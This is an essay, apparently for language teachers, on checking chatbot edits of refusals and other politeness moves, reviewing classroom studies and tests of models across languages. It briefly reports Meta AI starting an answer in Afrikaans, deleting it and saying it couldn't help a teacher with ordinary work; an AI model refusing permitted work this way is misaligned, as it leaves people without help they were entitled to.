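In the groups, students mark the parts of each message, such as thanks, apology, reason and offer of another time, and compare the order. *Developing Adaptive English Communication Skills through Generative AI–Based Teaching Materials* (Kubota and Kawamura, 2026) cites research from 1990 in which English speakers tended to begin with something positive and then apologise or give a reason, whatever the other person's rank, while Japanese speakers tended to apologise first to a superior. The class can test this against its own messages and will probably find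 exceptions. "What would you say to this lecturer?" is a better question than "How do Japanese people refuse?", because no student should have to speak for a country. The teacher should also not settle disagreements by vote. If ten of the 16 students speak Spanish, their habits would win because they are the majority, which is also how some of the bias gets into language models.

For the first AI version, all students use the same prompt with no context, such as "Improve this voice message." If 11 of the 16 results contain "Thank you so much for thinking of me", the class has found one of the tool's defaults. Students then describe the lecturer and the favour in a second prompt, so they can see how much of the problem came from missing information.

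For the recordings, the teacher can ask five or six people of different ages and backgrounds, including proficient L2 speakers, to leave a voice message turning down the same request. The speakers should not see the AI versions beforehand. As in a DCT, their refusals have no real consequences, but students hear the hesitations and tone of voice that a written answer leaves out. Teachers of Italian can also use LADDER, a collection of digital messages compiled for teaching pragmatics.

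*Exploring pragmatic competence in "New Italians"* (2026) examined refusals and cancellations in voice messages by 101 L2 speakers who had passed an intermediate Italian exam. The messages tended to be long and repetitive, with many greetings. Four untrained native speakers accepted many ways of refusing, but marked down messages that were incoherent or whose purpose was unclear. So the first thing to check in any refusal is whether the listener will know that the answer is no.

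Suppose a Vietnamese student wrote to the lecturer: "Hello teacher. I can't come on Saturday because my cousin is getting married. I'm very sorry." The chatbot returned: "Hi Dr Harris! Thank you so much for thinking of me! I truly appreciate the opportunity, but I have a prior family commitment on Saturday. I hope it's a great success!" Her group might go through the edits like this:

| The chatbot's edit | What the group notices | Her decision |
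|---|---|---|
| "Hello teacher" becomes "Hi Dr Harris" | "Teacher" is respectful in Vietnamese, but no one in the recordings uses it | Keep |
| Adds two sentences of thanks | Most of the speakers thank the lecturer once, briefly | Change to "Thanks for asking me" |
| The wedding becomes "a prior family commitment" | Most speakers give the real reason, and the vague one sounds evasive | Reject |
| Deletes "I'm very sorry" | Speakers differ | Reject, because she would feel rude without it |

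She ends up with "Hi Dr Harris, thanks for asking me. I can't come on Saturday because my cousin is getting married. I'm very sorry." This is closer to her own message than to the chatbot's, and she can defend each choice.

Teachers should expect some students to reject advice they understand. In *The pragmatic resistance of Chinese learners of Korean*, Chen (2022) found that 46 upper-intermediate learners chose to resist native Korean norms in over 40% of their answers. Some of these answers followed Chinese norms and others followed neither country's. The reasons included personality, multilingual identity and life history. If a student's final version still sounds blunt, the teacher can ask the student whether that was intentional.

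### How a similar course went in Japan

Kubota and Kawamura tried several of these ideas with 26 students at Shizuoka University. They held five sessions, one each on listener responses such as "really?", requests, refusals, dodging a question, and suggestions. Each session began with about 15 minutes on its topic. The students first thought about how they handled it in Japanese, then saw English examples and practised in pairs. For homework, they typed conversations with a customised version of Gemini, which played five characters per session who differed in rank and closeness. When a student refused, Gemini was meant to suggest an alternative or try again, so the student had to refuse more than once. It then gave feedback in Japanese on appropriateness, with little attention to grammar.

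Everyone who answered the final questionnaire agreed that choosing expressions that suit the situation is important, and 92% said they had varied their wording for different people. But only 64% disagreed with the statement that there is little need to adjust one's wording to the listener. Kubota and Kawamura did not test the students before and after or use a comparison group, so the results show only what students thought they had learned.

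Students were less sure about the conversations, which 76% rated as natural. Gemini sometimes repeated a request after a clear refusal, and some students wanted more example phrases before starting.

Finding the mistakes in one published conversation would make a good class exercise. Gemini, playing a friend, asked about the student's break-up and then changed the subject to a new Italian restaurant. Its feedback praised the student for changing the subject, which Gemini itself had done. Gemini had also called the student's break-up "my messy love life". Students who found these errors themselves would have good reason to read later feedback more carefully.

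### Critical AI literacy, and whether teaching it works

Teachers call this kind of questioning critical AI literacy. It means learning to question a tool's output and defaults as well as to operate it. For example, a student who knows how to get a more polite email out of a chatbot would also ask whose idea of politeness it is, what the chatbot assumed about the reader, and what it left out. Sun (2026), in *Conceptualizing critical AI literacy in writing education*, argues that discussions of AI literacy often focus on knowing about tools and using them strategically, and neglect the role of power.

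Much of the writing here is advice. *Critical Digital Applications of Generative AI in L2 Classrooms*, published by the English teachers' association TESOL, recommends replacing questions about what AI says is correct with "How and for whom does AI listen, judge, or misjudge?" The conference session *Debugging the Machine* adapts familiar reading, writing and discussion tasks so that students look for places where meaning breaks down in AI text. In *Pragmatics, Generative AI, and the Language Classroom*, a workshop by Lee, Ronald and Saito (2024), Ronald suggested using both the strengths and the faults of AI-written conversations to teach pragmatic awareness. These suggestions are sensible, but they come without evidence that students learn from them.

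*Critical thinking in the age of generative AI* (Cong-Lem, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025), the study closest to a controlled trial, compared 38 university students in Vietnam who took a 90-minute workshop on using ChatGPT critically with 34 who did not. The workshop group did significantly better afterwards, even when adjusting for earlier scores, gender, and AI knowledge and skill. The effects on analysis, reasoning, weighing evidence and open-mindedness were large, at 0.94 to 1.23 standard deviations.

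The gains from an hour and a half may be so large partly because the test was close to what the workshop taught. The groups were also not randomly assigned, and a single test afterwards can't show whether the gains lasted. The study measured general critical thinking, so it doesn't show whether these students would have noticed an unsuitable apology.

Pérez-Paredes, Curry and Aguado Jiménez (2025), in *Integrating critical corpus and AI literacies in applied linguistics*, taught students to check language against a corpus, a searchable collection of real texts. The 37 students, mostly Spanish speakers at a university in southern Europe, looked up words for personality and relationships on the British sites in a large web corpus. They also used ChatGPT to decide between active and passive verbs in newspaper extracts. Few of the students knew corpus tools beforehand, but the students came to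 value them. Their opinions of ChatGPT's reliability were mixed.

Pérez-Paredes and colleagues conclude that skill in using a corpus can help students become more critical of AI. This is plausible because a student who has seen how people use a word can compare ChatGPT's answer with that usage. But the study had no comparison group and covered vocabulary and grammar. A web corpus is also less useful for studying refusals, since it rarely records who was refusing whom.

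There seems to be no published trial of whether critical AI literacy helps students catch a tool's mistakes about politeness. Such a trial would have to include good edits as well as bad ones, because students can become more suspicious without becoming better judges. A simple score is

discernment = share of bad edits rejected − share of good edits rejected

Suppose that students reject 30% of bad edits and 10% of good ones before a course, and 70% and 50% after it. They catch more than twice as many bad edits, but their discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 20 points both times, so they have only learned to reject edits more often.

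### What teachers in three places noticed

School teachers already do much of this checking when they prepare lessons. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Cultural Distance Between Models Default and Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers who used AI in their teaching, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. They define cultural distance as the gap between an AI tool's default culture and what a classroom needs, and judge it by how much work the teacher has to do. The table shows how many teachers in each place mentioned each kind of experience, counted from the study's list of participants.

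| Task | Work needed | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to parents and students | Little | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Ideas for engaging activities | Little | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Test questions at the right level | A lot | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Activities based on local culture | A lot | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Under-documented languages and traditions | No amount was enough | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Topics or tools blocked by policy | No amount was enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |

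Teachers used AI suggestions for activities with few changes. A South African physics teacher, for example, used a suggestion to have students push against a tree and discuss whether they were doing any work. Cultural material took more effort to adapt. Another South African teacher found the AI's suggestions about Shakespeare vague and rewrote them to connect the plays with local marriage customs.

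Most of the failures that no one could fix involved language. A teacher of Sepedi, one of South Africa's official languages, gave up after ChatGPT sometimes answered his Sepedi questions in Sesotho, a related language. Meta AI began an answer in Afrikaans for another teacher, then deleted it and said it couldn't help. In Taiwan, a teacher found that ChatGPT could not tell apart two Indigenous dishes of marinated raw meat, and she usually had to ask village elders about such things.

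Messages to parents needed little work, which is surprising because models often misjudge politeness. The messages may have been suitable as written. A special education teacher in Taiwan asked ChatGPT how to tell a parent that an autistic child would have to change schools. She followed its advice, which included letting the child play at the new school beforehand, and the move went smoothly.

But Xiao and colleagues did not ask any parents what they thought of the messages. The Sepedi teacher could see at once that an answer was in the wrong language, but it is harder to notice that a message is slightly too cheerful for a Taiwanese parent, especially for a teacher who is relieved to have something to send. Only one of the ten Taiwanese teachers mentioned messages as an easy task, compared with six of the Americans. This difference may mean little, because the numbers are small, the teachers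 chose what to bring up in the interviews, and Xiao and colleagues did not set out to compare countries.

### What teachers know about pragmatics

A teacher can catch a tool's errors only if she would recognise them in a student's work. Tosounidou and Terkourafi (2025), in *L2 Pragmatics Instruction in the Greek EFL Classroom*, tested 72 Greek teachers of English with an average of 17 years' teaching experience. In one scenario, someone asks a colleague what she thought of a student's paper, and she replies, "Well, I thought it was well-typed." Only 37.5% of the teachers recognised this as criticism, while 47% took it literally. They did better with a half-hearted apology ("Very sorry, but you were in my way!"). The researchers considered a low appropriateness rating correct, and 62.5% of the teachers gave it one.

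The teachers also wrote a complaint, an offer and a refusal. Three raters scored each one on five criteria, worth up to seven points apiece. The refusal, which turned down hitchhikers going the other way, averaged 24.3 out of 35. The overall average was 23.9.

Tosounidou and Terkourafi call this result above average and sufficient for teaching pragmatics. It is above the middle of the scale, but they had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether these teachers did better than others would. They give the overall score as 68%, but the lowest possible score was 5, not 0, so the teachers were about 63% of the way from the worst possible score to the best. A reviewer for the journal also objected that two comprehension questions and three writing tasks were too few to support claims of high competence. Tosounidou and Terkourafi replied that a longer test would have put volunteers off.

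The most useful results for AI in the classroom don't depend on the exact score. Teachers tended to rate their own pragmatic abilities as near-native (5.5 out of 7), and their years of experience were unrelated to their test scores. A confident, experienced teacher may therefore still miss a problem. For example, a teacher who takes faint praise at face value could approve an AI-written compliment hedged so heavily that it sounds like criticism.

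Greek teachers strongly agreed that they need training in how to teach pragmatics (6.3 out of 7) but were lukewarm about the training they had received at university (3.9). Teachers outside Greece face this problem too. Glaser, in *Teachers’ awareness, knowledge and attitudes towards instruction in L2 pragmatics*, writes that pragmatics still has no fixed place in many training programmes. Beazidou, Tsatzali and Stavropoulou, in *EFL Teachers’ Attitudes Toward Intercultural Communicative Competence*, reviewed 30 studies and examined a gap between teachers' favourable views of intercultural teaching and what they do in class.

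Lack of time is the other obstacle. Greek teachers mentioned it most often in interviews, and several said that exams and parents' demand for certificates determine what they teach. Official guidance can give teachers a reason to make room for pragmatics. Japan's 2018 curriculum guidelines, which Kubota and Kawamura cite, require high school students to learn to choose expressions based on the purpose, the situation and the other person's reactions. The guidelines came out before ChatGPT, but a lesson on checking a chatbot's refusals would fit them well.

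### Choosing a tool

A tool that works well in English may work badly in the language a class is learning. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, tested six models in English, Hindi, Arabic, Persian, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. There were four tasks:

- identify the misunderstanding behind a student's wrong answer in maths
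- choose the feedback that fits the wrong answer
- guide a weaker model, playing a student, to the right answer in a maths problem without giving it away
- mark translations

The tutoring task gave the most uneven results. Its score combines how often the "student" got there with how often it got there without being told. Here are the scores of four of the models, out of 100:

| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Czech | Telugu |
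|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.0 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 44.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 43.8 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0 | 72.2 | 84.2 | 70.2 | 58.9 |
| Mistral Large | 82.0 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A school that chose a model by its English scores would have picked Llama, though Gemini was much better in Czech. The researchers read the Czech conversations and found that the language switched between levels of formality so often that it was distracting. They had not set out to test politeness, but a teacher of Czech could hardly use a conversation partner with this fault.

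The feedback task also gives reason for caution, because even in English the best model chose the right feedback only 53% of the time. The models tended to pick the comment written for the correct answer because it contained the most information, although it did not address the student's mistake. An AI tutor that did the same with refusals would give students a good example without explaining what was wrong with their own answer.

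Gupta and colleagues advise checking that a model works in the target language on the task in question before using it with students. This is good advice, even though their scores are out of date and of little use for judging pragmatics. Three of the four tasks concern maths, and a program translated the material, so some of the poor results may come from bad translations. In the tutoring task, the weaker model's Czech or Telugu may also have contributed. The only language-teaching task tested whether a model would give a translation a lower mark after one word had been replaced at random, which is a far cruder error than a pragmatic one such as an unsuitable apology.

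A teacher can test a tool's feedback in an afternoon. She collects ten refusals in the target language, five that suit their situations and five with a known fault, and asks two or three speakers of the language to confirm which are which. She then asks the tool for feedback on each refusal and counts how many of the faults it finds and how many of the good refusals it wrongly corrects. She needs both counts because a tool that criticises everything will find all five faults but won't help her students tell suitable refusals from faulty ones.

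In a class with several first languages, the teacher should also check the tool's explanations in each language her students will use. A tool may explain English refusals clearly in Spanish but make mistakes in Telugu or Sepedi. Speakers of those languages would then get worse help than their classmates, and a teacher who doesn't speak them wouldn't notice unless she asked her students.
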